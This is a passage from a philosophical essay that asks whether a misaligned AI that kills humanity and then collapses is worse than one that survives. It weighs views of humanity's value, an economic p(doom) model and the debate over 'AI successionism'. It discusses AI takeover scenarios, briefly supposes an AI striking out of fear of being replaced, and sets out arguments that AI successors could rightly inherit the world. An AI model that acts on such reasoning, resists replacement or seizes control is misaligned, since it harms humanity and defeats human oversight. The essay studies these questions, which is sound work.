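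The analogy with an individual life makes it harder to count an AI's finishing humanity's work as good for humanity. An AI could presumably complete a theory of the universe, which is a common example of unfinished business. But if a burglar killed a composer and then finished her symphony, her life would have gone no better. Other work, such as bringing peace to nations, would be impossible once their citizens were all dead.

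The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas called humans the "foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", because they are the only creatures known to be able to take moral responsibility for what they do. An AI that understood moral reasons could perhaps keep that foothold even if it behaved badly, since a murderer is still responsible for murder. Jonas described a duty to preserve human life, so he would probably have rejected an AI as a substitute, but his reason for the duty does not depend on biology.

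The German philosopher Günther Anders wrote that extinction would make the dead die a second time, because nobody would remember them. A surviving AI might hold more information about past people than any library, though storing that information may not count as remembering them. If the AI collapsed too, the records would decay.

If we value humanity itself, an AI's survival counts for much less. Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. The first is to maximize the number of happy lives, and the second is that humanity has *final value* (it is valuable for its own sake) and sustaining it is the right response to that value. Frick thinks humanity is special for its language, reason, moral sense, art and sense of history, all of which an AI could have. But wanting to preserve something is different from wanting its qualities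 to exist somewhere, and a curator who loses a Vermeer, for example, does not get it back by buying an equally good painting.

### Whether an AI could count as humanity

Some further-loss views count a surviving AI as part of humanity by definition. Torres notes that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future is best. Two people may both want to prevent "human extinction", though one of them would be content to see *Homo sapiens* replaced. Bostrom and the philosophers Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill all define humanity broadly enough to include some nonhumans.

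| Who proposes it | What counts as humanity | Whether a surviving AI would count |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Intelligent life that originated on Earth | Yes, if it is intelligent |
| Ord | Humans, and any new moral agents they give rise to | Only if it can respond to moral reasons |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Humans, and descendants with at least comparable moral status | Only if it is a descendant with that status |
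| Finneron-Burns | Human beings with reason, culture and flourishing lives | No |

If the AI killed everyone and then collapsed, humanity would be extinct under all four definitions. If the AI survived, the killing would still be a terrible crime, but under some of the definitions humanity would not be extinct.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns uses imagined cases to defend the narrow definition. In one, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but she expects most people to think that humanity has ended, which suggests that humanity requires more than human bodies. She also denies that capacities alone are enough, because if only reason, art and flourishing mattered, the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would be no loss once machines had them. The philosopher Derek Shiller roughly accepts this conclusion and argues that people should engineer their own extinction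 to free resources for AIs with better lives.

She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why human bodies should matter. It would make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots wrote the symphonies, but it matters to humans because they feel kinship with their own kind. She concludes that it is "no better for intelligent life to continue with no humans" than for humanity to go extinct.

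This is the plainest statement of the view that the AI's survival would not make up for any of the loss. Its weakness is that kinship is something humans care about, and neither outcome contains any humans. Finneron-Burns can answer that people alive now are making the comparison, and that nobody can judge from the point of view of the cosmos. That is fair, but it makes the result a judgment from one species' standpoint, and Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has called such preferences speciesist.

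### The human-only view as a formula

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build the human-only assumption into an economic model. (The phrase "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable.) They ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for the faster growth that a powerful AI could bring. The planner maximizes

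*W* = ∫ *e*^(−*ρt*) · *u*(*C*(*t*)) · *M*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to infinity.

Here *C*(*t*) is human consumption at time *t*, *u* is the utility people get from it, and *M*(*t*) is the probability that humanity is still alive. The discount rate *ρ* reduces the weight of later years.

After extinction *M* is zero, so every later moment contributes nothing. In one of the failures Growiec and Prettner describe, the AI takes over and maximizes some good of its own, such as paperclips. The AI's objective has the same form as the planner's, with paperclips in place of human consumption, but *W* includes neither the paperclips nor any happiness or agony the AI might feel. Immediate extinction is therefore worth exactly zero, whether the AI collapses the next day or fills the galaxy.

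The planner should take the gamble only if (1 − *p*)*W*ₐ is at least *W*₀, where *p* is the chance of immediate extinction, *W*₀ is the value of a future without AI takeover and *W*ₐ is the value of a future with a perfectly aligned AI. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ. This is 0.28% with a discount rate of 3%, growth of 30% a year under AI and a level of risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. It is 45% if they assume less risk aversion, so that utility can rise without limit as people get richer.

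If the world after extinction had a value *V* instead of zero, the highest acceptable risk would be (*W*ₐ − *W*₀)/(*W*ₐ − *V*). An AI civilization worth half as much as the best human future would raise this limit from 0.28% to only 0.56%, and one worth 90% as much would raise it to 2.8%. A civilization full of suffering, with a negative *V*, would lower the limit below 0.28%. The planner would therefore remain cautious about building AI even on a fairly generous view of AI successors, but the ranking of mutual collapse against a persisting successor would change if *V* were anything but zero.

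The 0.28% figure also depends heavily on the model's value for current consumption. The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to stay alive, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, getting richer adds almost nothing to utility. If the multiple were 20, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 14%.

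Formally, this is a further-loss view, since the planner counts the years without people as a loss even if everyone died painlessly. But the loss is much smaller than on Parfit's view. At a discount rate of 3%, the first century accounts for 95% of the total value of a steady stream of utility, and a year of human life a thousand years from now has about a ten-trillionth of the weight of a year today.

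### Three comparisons

Suppose an AI uses a pathogen to kill every human within a week. In one world, the AI loses power two weeks later. In another, it has enough robots and solar panels to carry on. The two worlds are equally bad on equivalence views, on Finneron-Burns's view, and in the economic model. The second could be better on views that value unfinished science or moral agency, if the AI's science or agency counts. People dying that week might be comforted that something would live on, or might hate the thought that their killer would inherit the Earth. Those feelings count on an equivalence view, but they depend on what people believe will happen, not on what the AI does after they are dead.

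The manner of death matters more. Suppose that in a mutual collapse people starve over a winter, whereas an AI that survives kills them instantly. On an equivalence view, mutual collapse is then clearly worse. How much worse depends on whether being dead harms the person who has died. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus hold that it does not, so an instant and painless extinction would not be bad at all, while the starvation would be. Their opponents think death harms people by depriving them of the rest of their lives. On their view, both outcomes involve more than eight billion very serious losses, and starvation makes the mutual collapse worse still.

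Slow extinction could also cause a kind of suffering that other disasters do not, which supports Torres's claim that catastrophes that cause extinction differ in kind from others. People in trouble often console one another by saying that it is not the end of the world, but people who knew that humanity was dying out could not. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many people who expected imminent extinction would lose their attachment to much of what makes their lives valuable.

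The economic model cannot represent any of this. Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption never falls below the minimum needed for life, so a living person's utility is never negative. In their model, starving over a winter is therefore at least as good as dying suddenly, which is surely wrong. Someone like Parfit would accept that one death is worse than the other, but would think the difference tiny compared with the loss of all later generations.

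Suppose that 100,000 people survive if the AI collapses and none survive if it persists. On an equivalence view, these outcomes are almost equally bad, because the survivors are only about one person in 80,000. On Parfit's view, the difference between them could matter more than any other, provided that the survivors' descendants eventually recover.

Finneron-Burns gives less weight to mere survival. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. She says humanity would be over even though humans were not extinct. Bostrom likewise counts a small population living miserably as an existential catastrophe. This view is convincing for two people but seems too harsh for 100,000 farmers with songs, laws and families. Most people in history lived much like that, and few would say humanity did not exist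 then.

In the economic model, the result depends heavily on whether the planner cares about average or total utility. Growiec and Prettner describe a failure in which the AI stops working after people have come to depend on it, leaving them to rebuild with their own labor, perhaps from a primitive state and amid violent conflict. Suppose 10,000 people survived such a collapse and lived forever after at twice the minimum. With the preferred settings for the model, a planner who cared about average utility would value this outcome at about 29% of a future without AI takeover. If the planner cared about total utility instead, the outcome would be worth less than a millionth of that future.

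### The AI's own welfare

These views appear to leave out nearly everything that might happen after the last human dies. The AI could be a *moral patient*, a being whose welfare or preferences matter for their own sake. Even if its civilization contained trillions of minds in agony, the economic model would assign that outcome the same value as a planet with no minds on it.

An equivalence theorist can reply that the view concerns only how bad human extinction is, not how good or bad the whole universe is. The AIs' suffering would then be a separate evil. This is a reasonable defense, but a theorist who uses it must give up the claim that the AI's fate makes no difference, because one outcome could be much worse overall than another with the same human losses.

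The usual argument for setting *L* at zero is that an empty world contains nobody who could be harmed. That reasoning doesn't apply to a world full of suffering AIs, so anyone who accepts it and believes that AIs can suffer should consider such a world worse than mutual collapse. The argument doesn't make a happy civilization better than an empty world, since its members would have lost nothing by never existing. However, if the AI was already conscious when the power failed, its own end might also be a harm, and mutual collapse would have one or many more victims.

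Those who rely on attachment to the species can say that people are entitled to put their own kind first. Parents are entitled to put their own children first too, but few think that the pain of a stranger's child counts for nothing. Kinship might justify giving human losses more weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring AI suffering. Another reply is that the AI would probably not feel anything. This may be true, but then the AI has no welfare to count, and the human-only view isn't needed to exclude it.

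### Equally bad is not equally likely

Even if the two outcomes would be equally bad with the same deaths, they would probably not kill the same people. Mutual collapse is likely to kill more people than an AI that survives, but it is less likely to kill everyone, so the human-only views disagree about which outcome is worse.

This comparison counts the deaths of everyone now alive as one unit of badness. On Greenblatt's guesses, a lasting takeover kills half of humanity and has a 25% chance of causing extinction. If mutual collapse kills 99% and has a 5% chance of causing extinction, it is about twice as bad on an equivalence view. A further-loss view adds a loss *L* for the absence of humanity, so the expected badness is 0.5 + 0.25*L* for the takeover and 0.99 + 0.05*L* for the collapse. These are equal when *L* is about 2.5. If *L* is larger, mutual collapse is the better outcome. On Sagan's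 count of future people, *L* would be in the tens of thousands.

The calculation assumes that the survivors of a collapse always recover and that life under the AI's rule is as good as a free human future. If *L* is very large and only the first assumption is dropped, mutual collapse is still better as long as the survivors have at least a 79% chance of recovering. If a future under the AI's rule is also worth only half as much as a free one, a chance of about 40% is enough.

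## Views that give a surviving AI civilization value of its own

On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, whoever has that welfare. The welfare of an AI civilization therefore counts even if no humans belong to it. If its members would have good lives, it is worse for an AI to kill everyone and then collapse than to kill everyone and survive for a billion years, because the collapse prevents a great deal of welfare.

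### Barnett's argument

In 2024, Matthew Barnett argued in detail for valuing a surviving AI civilization. He concluded that total utilitarians have only weak reasons to work on *alignment*, the effort to build AI that shares human preferences.

Barnett starts from the total view, which is impartial between species and counts any being that is a moral patient. He thinks AIs can be moral patients, either because they are conscious or because, on some versions of utilitarianism, having preferences is enough. He thinks even preferences that look silly could count. People get real satisfaction from owning a luxury watch, and he doesn't see why an AI's desire for a paperclip should count for less.

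He doubts, though, that real AIs would want paperclips. Developers train them largely on human writing, so he expects even misaligned AIs to form their preferences from human ideas about what is valuable. He admits that an AI might learn those ideas without caring about them.

Barnett also argues that if people kept the universe, few would aim to fill it with happy beings, as a total utilitarian would. People breed animals mainly to eat them, and they protect wild land that could hold data centers full of happy AIs. He expects people with obedient AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs producing this wealth were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper than unconscious ones, as it would in an economy that AIs ran for themselves.

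He concludes that an AI civilization could be worth about as much as a human one, or more, and that alignment is plausibly close to neutral on the total view.

The comparison with human selfishness is the weakest step, because a future can be very good even if most people in it are selfish. If people devote 1% of their resources to deliberately creating good lives, and this produces a thousand times as much welfare per unit as ordinary consumption does by accident, that 1% contributes about ten times as much welfare as the other 99%. So it matters most whether an AI civilization would have altruists of its own. Barnett thinks AIs might turn out more utilitarian than people, which he considers a low bar.

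One skeptic doubts this because of how human altruism may have evolved. Animals first helped their kin, then partners who could return the favor. Once people could gossip, cheating one person damaged a reputation with everybody, so being generous to everyone became an advantage, and some people extended the habit to strangers who could never repay them. An AI might never have needed a good reputation among equals. It would have read a great deal by people who did, but that may not have made it kind. The two civilizations could therefore be roughly equal in value, but there is no good reason to assume this by default. Even one participant in the debate who had considerable sympathy for misaligned AIs valued building them tomorrow at only 15% of building aligned ones tomorrow, partly out of concern for people alive now. The opponent in that exchange guessed 10 to 30%.

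### Why mutual collapse is like an asteroid

Nick Bostrom argued that utilitarians should prioritize reducing existential risk over almost everything else, because an existential catastrophe would prevent an enormous future population from existing. Barnett replies that this reasoning conflates extinction with replacement. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilization, but a misaligned AI that did so would probably build its own.

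Barnett later used this to argue against the *longtermist* case for slowing AI, which rests on the importance of the very long-run future. If AIs replaced humanity, some eight billion people would die. He calls that an absolute disaster, but local and short-term, because it would not prevent 10²³ future lives, as an asteroid might.

Mutual collapse removes this contrast. An AI that kills everyone and stops working two weeks later has the same effect as the asteroid, so Bostrom's argument applies to it in full. Even if a remnant survived and had a 99% chance of rebuilding, the expected loss would be 10²¹ lives, more than 100 billion times the present population. So people who accept everything Barnett says about AI successors still have a very strong reason to fear an AI that is able to destroy civilization before it can run one.

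People who hold these views should therefore hope that AI becomes self-sufficient before it becomes dangerous. Slowing all AI development equally would not help much, because it would delay both. Building robots and automated mines sooner might help, but it would be bad for people alive now because it would remove an AI's reason to spare its human workers.

A reader pointed out a serious flaw in Barnett's argument about slowing AI. The argument works only if the AI future and the human future are almost exactly equal in value. Eight billion lives are about one part in 12.5 trillion of 10²³ lives. If the two futures differ by more than that, the difference matters more than the deaths of everyone alive today.

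Barnett could answer that nobody knows which future would be better, so the expected difference may be close to zero. But the possible gains and losses would have to cancel almost exactly. Suppose the AI future will be either 10% better or 10% worse than the human one. If the chance that it is worse is 51%, the expected loss is 0.2% of the future, or 2 × 10²⁰ lives. Barnett could also argue that the gap might close with time, so a takeover this century would make little difference in the long run. That may be true, but the same reasoning would weaken the longtermist case for nearly everything.

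The flaw doesn't affect the claim that no successor remains if both humanity and the AI collapse. Barnett only has to show that an AI civilization has a value above zero to establish that it is better than an empty universe. It could be a thousandth as good as a human future and still be much better than nothing.

### The charge of speciesism

Barnett thinks many people oppose AI successors because they want to preserve the human species itself, apart from the people in it. He calls this speciesist, because it rules out in advance that an AI civilization could be equally valuable. He also objects that someone who held this view would accept a hundred-year delay to a cure for aging, and billions of early deaths, if this reduced the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google's cofounder Larry Page reportedly made the same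 charge, dismissing efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense".

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel answers that nothing is valuable from a cosmic vantage point, because value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us." This is a good reason for living people to refuse to be replaced but, like Finneron-Burns's appeal to kinship, it is less helpful for comparing two worlds without people. Things may still be valuable to someone if the AI survives, but not if it collapses too.

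In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues against the impartial view by warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. One critic objected that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because he dislikes its conclusions, though slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. The critic is right that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a principle. But Hendrycks's warning is about what powerful people might do, and it could be sound even if the principle is true.

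Another response is to accept impartiality but dispute the forecast. Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, would count it as a win if the future held strange artificial minds having their own strange kinds of fun, but he expects AI to make the future bleak. The charge of speciesism therefore doesn't apply to him. Many of the people who most fear AI hold a similar position, so much of their disagreement with Barnett is about what AIs will be like.

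The harshest reply compares AI successors to colonists. One utilitarian in the wider debate would welcome a painless human extinction if people had decided never to leave Earth and AIs could use the energy to support happier minds. A critic answered that the same reasoning would have justified killing the native peoples of the Americas, since the colonists could support a much larger population on the same land. This is a convincing argument against killing people to make room for others, but the AI has already done the killing in both outcomes compared here. One can condemn the conquest of the Americas without thinking it would have been better if the colonists had then died out too.

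### Christiano's test for a good successor

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in a 2018 essay when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He guessed that such an AI, pursuing its own ends across the universe, might recover about 25% of the value that people lose by failing to build an aligned one, but said more thought could move the figure down to zero or above 90%.

People who expect to be happy with whatever AIs choose to do often think of AIs as children who will grow up to make their own strange art. Christiano thinks comparing them to corporations is just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread from star to star, maximizing profit or some distorted version of it. This might be valuable in itself, but we shouldn't assume so.

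Christiano also distinguishes being a moral patient, which makes it wrong to mistreat an AI, from having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. A moral patient can want terrible things, as many people do. For the long-run future, he cares mostly about the AI's preferences, since they determine what it builds. He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two and go from arguing that AIs deserve kindness to arguing that they deserve control of the universe. Companies could add to the confusion by designing AIs to seem so sympathetic that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

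Barnett partly avoids this problem, because he holds that satisfying an AI's preferences is good for the AI whatever it builds. But his view counts only the AI's own satisfaction. Christiano doubts that much value would arise as a by-product of other goals, since nobody would be trying to produce it.

His test for a good successor is whether handing the world to the unaligned AI would be at least as good as taking a gamble with a 90% chance of building an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the future under an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so an unaligned AI passes only if its future would be at least 90% as good as an aligned AI's. An AI that matched his 25% guess would fall far short.

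A successor can fail this test and still be much better than mutual collapse. If the AI's civilization is worth a fraction *a* of a good human future, and survivors of a collapse have a chance *r* of regaining such a future, the collapse is worse whenever *a* is greater than *r*. If no one survives, *r* is close to zero unless something else takes humanity's place, so almost any successor with positive value is better than collapse. If some people survive, the comparison is much closer. In the model of collapse and recovery described earlier, a preindustrial society had a 23% chance of becoming interstellar, close to Christiano's 25%. Neither number is reliable enough to show which outcome is worse.

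Christiano's example of an AI that might pass is deliberately far-fetched. People simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilization a little less mature than their own. Then they show its members the real world and hand them control. These beings would be AIs because they ran on computers, but they would have evolved much as humans did. If every civilization in the universe did this, each would give up its home and receive another inside somebody else's simulation. Christiano thinks that would be better than each of them taking a 10% risk of extinction.

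Selfish civilizations would spoil the arrangement by accepting new worlds without giving up their own, so the simulators would let a civilization out only if it seemed willing to do the same for others. One reader objected that predicting how an alien society will behave could be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano thought it would be easier, since anyone who could rerun evolution could also run many tests.

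He finds the golden rule persuasive here. A good neighbor in the cosmos might choose to give an alien mind a chance rather than gamble with everyone's future. But even if people knew how to build an AI that was probably a good successor, he would rather they built an aligned one, because they could then hand over the universe later if they decided they should. Barnett rejects a similar argument as biased toward human values. He thinks people alive today will be replaced anyway, by AIs or by later generations of humans. Barnett has a point about values, but if neither humanity nor the AI survives, nobody will be left to decide who should inherit the universe.

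### Who would welcome a successor, and on what terms

Some people in the field would welcome almost any successor to humanity that was capable enough. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in July 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", as Jacobin reports. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his view that the succession is inevitable. In these remarks, Sutton sets no conditions on what the AIs should value. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, wants to advance what he sees as the universe's drive toward greater intelligence. According to Vox, he has written that his movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

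The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that AIs would be descendants of human culture, and that much of the fear of them is fear of a future with unfamiliar values, which biological descendants would also bring. This argument supports AIs that learn from people and gradually take over their work much more strongly than it supports an AI that destroys humanity.

Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market, sets conditions on which AI should succeed us. In September 2025 he held a symposium in New York on what he calls a "Worthy Successor". In his speech there, as Vox describes it, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, he thinks we should let it. Shapiro (2026), who once believed something similar but no longer does, describes him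 in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* as arguing that we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. The torch metaphor makes the collapse of both humanity and the AI look especially bad, because consciousness would end if humans were its only carriers. But it gives no reason to value the survival of an AI that was never conscious.

The research organization Forethought has considered the case for handing the future to AIs that pursue what is good. By default, the future is likely to fall far short of the best possible one, so a handoff would only have to do better than that. Human values will also change greatly over long periods. One compromise would be to govern the space around Earth by today's values and use distant regions for whatever is most valuable, but an AI that seized power by force would not offer this.

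| Who | What the successor must have | Whether an AI that killed everyone and survived would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton, Verdon | Superior intelligence | Probably |
| Hanson | Descent from human culture | Perhaps, as a violent descendant |
| Barnett | Welfare or satisfied preferences | Yes, if its members were moral patients |
| Faggella | Consciousness, and moral value beyond the human | Only if it flourished in ways that people would admire |
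| Christiano | A future at least 90% as good as an aligned one | Very unlikely |
| Forethought | A real commitment to what is good | Almost certainly not |

The last column gives judgments about what each position implies, because none of these people discussed that exact case. Mutual collapse looks worst on the least demanding views, because they count almost any surviving AI as an heir.

### The dispute over "AI successionism"

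In 2026 this became a public argument. Samuel used the name "AI successionists" for people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and want to hand over the world to it, even if humans go extinct. She attended Faggella's symposium, along with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher at an AI company told her that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. By that reasoning, the human spirit would be lost if the AIs collapsed too.

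Samuel herself proposes a new humanism. She thinks defending humans exactly as they are is not enough, because farming has already reshaped human jaws and algorithms are now reshaping attention. The species will keep changing, so people need some way to decide which changes to accept.

The statistician Olle Häggström also wrote about successionism in his newsletter. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objected to the term in both cases, arguing that it hides a second group, who also expect *Homo sapiens* to give way but want the successors to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres's example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who argues that people must merge with machines and has signed up to have his brain digitized. These people may object strongly to being displaced by independent AIs, but Torres argues that the result for ordinary humans would be the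 same, because digital superbeings would find them useless and want their resources.

Torres is right that the two groups are different, and the difference affects what counts as an heir. Someone who hopes to become digital loses that future whether a misaligned AI survives or not. But the claim that superior beings would obviously let humans die out is too strong. People protect plenty of animals that are no use to them, and by Greenblatt's estimate, keeping humanity alive would take almost none of an AI's resources.

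Part of the dispute is about motives. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build dangerous technology want to believe that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good. Believing that AI deserves to inherit the world is one way to reconcile those wishes with the danger. This may well explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the next step in evolution (openparliament.ca).

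However, it is easy to read too much into short remarks. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.) Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took him to mean that AI should replace humans, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the remark terrifying. But Musk did not say there what should happen to people afterwards.

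By the end of the year, the debate had shifted from AI replacing humanity to AI controlling it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that people should give an all-powerful AI control over their future. Williams argues that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is closer to this belief than he admits. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it, but Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing, so the figure is at best a rough impression.

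Supporters of handing power to AI want a benevolent AI and expect people to live under it. Their view therefore offers little support for a misaligned AI taking power by killing people, and counting them as successionists makes successionism look more popular than it is.

### Whether a reckless AI would have been an heir

Saying that mutual collapse leaves humanity without an heir suggests that the AI would have been one if it had survived. Whether it would have been depends on why it collapsed.

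An AI might collapse only because it misjudged how many repairs its data centers needed. That engineering error would reveal little about its aims, and with a few thousand more robots the same AI might have built the kind of civilization that Barnett has in mind. An AI that took a desperate gamble because it expected its developers to replace it within a month may also have had long-term plans as rich as any other AI's. In both cases, the collapse may have been a real loss.

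In other cases, nothing was lost when the AI collapsed. A model with no goals beyond its current task would not have founded a civilization, however much electricity it had. If a chain of automated weapons systems destroyed the world's cities and one of them kept running on its own solar panels, it would go on watching for missiles. On the total view, its continued operation would add no value unless it had welfare of its own.

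People who value an AI civilization only if it meets moral conditions would reject most of these AIs. Christiano imagines simulators who look for civilizations that would rather trust a stranger than gamble with everyone's future, and the AI that collapses took that gamble and lost. But an AI that kills everyone and survives has also failed to treat others as it would want them to treat it. Its better planning doesn't show that it has better values. If anything, an AI that waited until it could safely do without people had longer to consider sparing them.

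People who care only about an AI's capability have a different reason to reject the one that collapsed, namely that it wasn't capable enough. They lose the better AI that people might have built ten years later. A surviving misaligned AI would probably prevent that too, whereas humans who survived a collapse could still build it after a few centuries or millennia. So even someone who welcomes AI succession could prefer a collapse with human survivors to a mediocre AI that held the universe forever.

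If a reckless AI survives, the best remaining hope is that it would improve. Many human states began with massacres and later became decent places to live, but their founders died and their grandchildren thought differently. An AI needn't die, and if it has long-term goals, it has a reason to keep them fixed, because a later version with different goals would stop pursuing them.

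## Views that rate an unconscious AI civilization no higher than an empty universe

An AI civilization could last for billions of years and still be worth nothing if no one in it ever felt anything. Nick Bostrom describes such a world in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and calls it "a Disneyland with no children". It has structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but it contains no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally.

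Some of the best-known people who fear AI expect a misaligned AI to build an unconscious civilization. If they are right and only conscious lives have value, then mutual collapse is hardly worse than a takeover by an AI that survives, because humanity's future is lost in both cases and the AI's future would have had no value.

Christiano argues that what an AI builds matters most, so its future can be good even if the AI isn't conscious. An unconscious AI with the right aims could fill the universe with happy minds. But if an AI mostly builds copies of itself, it matters a great deal whether it is conscious.

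### A scale with an empty universe as its dividing line

In 2022 Nate Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger set out a scale for grading the long-run future. It applies to the *reachable universe*, the part of space that a civilization starting from Earth could get to before cosmic expansion or well-defended aliens stopped it.

| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future achieves at least 95% of its potential value |
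| Weak Utopia | It loses 5% or more, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilizations, where far fewer bad things happen for no reason |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
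| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Soares then estimated that a misaligned AI would lead to Unconscious Meh with a probability of about 90% and Conscious Meh with about 10%, leaving almost nothing for the other five grades. His example of Unconscious Meh is a universe full of tiny molecular shapes that nobody has any use for. He called the numbers "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and gave them only because they are more informative than a phrase like "very unlikely".

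On these odds, a misaligned AI almost never makes the universe worse than an empty one. So if neither outcome left any humans, and nothing ever replaced them, Soares would have to rate the surviving AI at least as high as mutual collapse. The scale doesn't show how much higher, because Conscious Meh ranges from barely better than nothing to just short of a universe full of fairly happy people.

However, an unconscious civilization is as good as an empty universe only if the universe would otherwise have stayed empty. In the model described earlier, preindustrial survivors have a 23% chance of reaching the stars. An unconscious AI that took away this chance would be much worse than one that ran out of electricity. Aliens might also use the stars, and Soares expects a typical alien species to do far more good with them than a misaligned AI would.

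### What Soares and Yudkowsky think would be lost

In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict "mighty but hollow systems" that turn everything they touch into a wasteland. These AIs eventually consume even themselves to add one last point to whatever tally they were keeping, leaving a dead world with no one to appreciate it. On this forecast, the surviving AI also collapses, but much later and after using up far more of the universe.

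Both think conscious AIs would deserve rights, and they see a small chance that a takeover would produce curious, conscious AIs who killed everyone and then built a magnificent civilization. They would call that an atrocity, but a less tragic outcome than a wasteland.

Yudkowsky made a broader version of the argument in 2009, in *Value is Fragile*. He thinks a good future needs many things at once, and that losing just one can ruin it. An AI that lacked only the human dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Another might feel that it had made great discoveries or found true love without having done either. A third might make real discoveries but be unconscious, so nobody would enjoy them. The first two AIs are conscious, so on Yudkowsky's view a conscious successor could also be nearly worthless.

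Many people who hold the total view would disagree about the first AI. If all that counts is how good experiences feel, a billion years of the same delight contains a great deal of value, even if it looks dull from outside. So they would rate some of Soares's Conscious Meh futures much higher than Yudkowsky would.

### Whether a powerful AI would be conscious

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that consciousness is part of how humans think, but that other machinery could do the same work. In a sneeze, the muscles that force out the air are separate from whatever produces the feeling, so a brainless body given the right nerve signals could sneeze without feeling anything. They think thoughts work the same way, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic without a mathematician's experience of doing it. Evolution has also produced different solutions to the same problem, such as teeth in mammals and,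 in birds, a gizzard that grinds food with swallowed stones.

They accept that AI companies train their models to predict humans, which may give the models some of the machinery behind human feelings. But they expect a superintelligence to replace that machinery with something more efficient.

Yudkowsky and Soares's most abstract example is AIXI, a one-line equation for an ideal reasoner that could solve an enormous variety of problems. None of the equation's steps involves anything that looks like awareness. But AIXI would need infinite computing power. A real AI has to make do with a limited amount, and consciousness may be one way minds do that. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if powerful planning needs consciousness, the reason must be something that AIXI leaves out.

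Matthew Barnett replies in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that consciousness doesn't seem to be a rare accident. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in two such different brains, it could probably arise again. Barnett adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and an AI could process information that way too. An AI that had to cope with the physical world might also face the pressures that led animals to evolve consciousness. He suspects it may even be difficult to create an AI civilization without consciousness.

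If octopuses are conscious, they are good evidence that human consciousness was not a one-off, but weaker evidence about whether machines would be conscious. Octopuses and humans both evolved, and both have nerve cells and bodies that they must protect from injury. Someone who agreed with Soares could accept that animals keep evolving consciousness and still expect an AI to work without it, as airplanes fly without feathers.

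Barnett's claim about theories also has exceptions. VanRullen explains in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025) that under integrated information theory and biological naturalism, conventional computer chips could not support consciousness, whatever program they ran. They could under other theories, such as global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all the parts in charge of perception, action, memory and language. A computer could be built to do something similar.

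VanRullen agrees with Soares that intelligence and consciousness are separate. He thinks an AI's intelligence makes it dangerous, and that making a stupid AI conscious would not make it any smarter. He also doubts that the language models of 2025 were conscious, because he assumes that experience requires *grounding*, which means knowing from perception and action how words, sights and movements relate to one another. People connect the word "chocolate" with its smell and taste, while a language model connects it mainly with other words.

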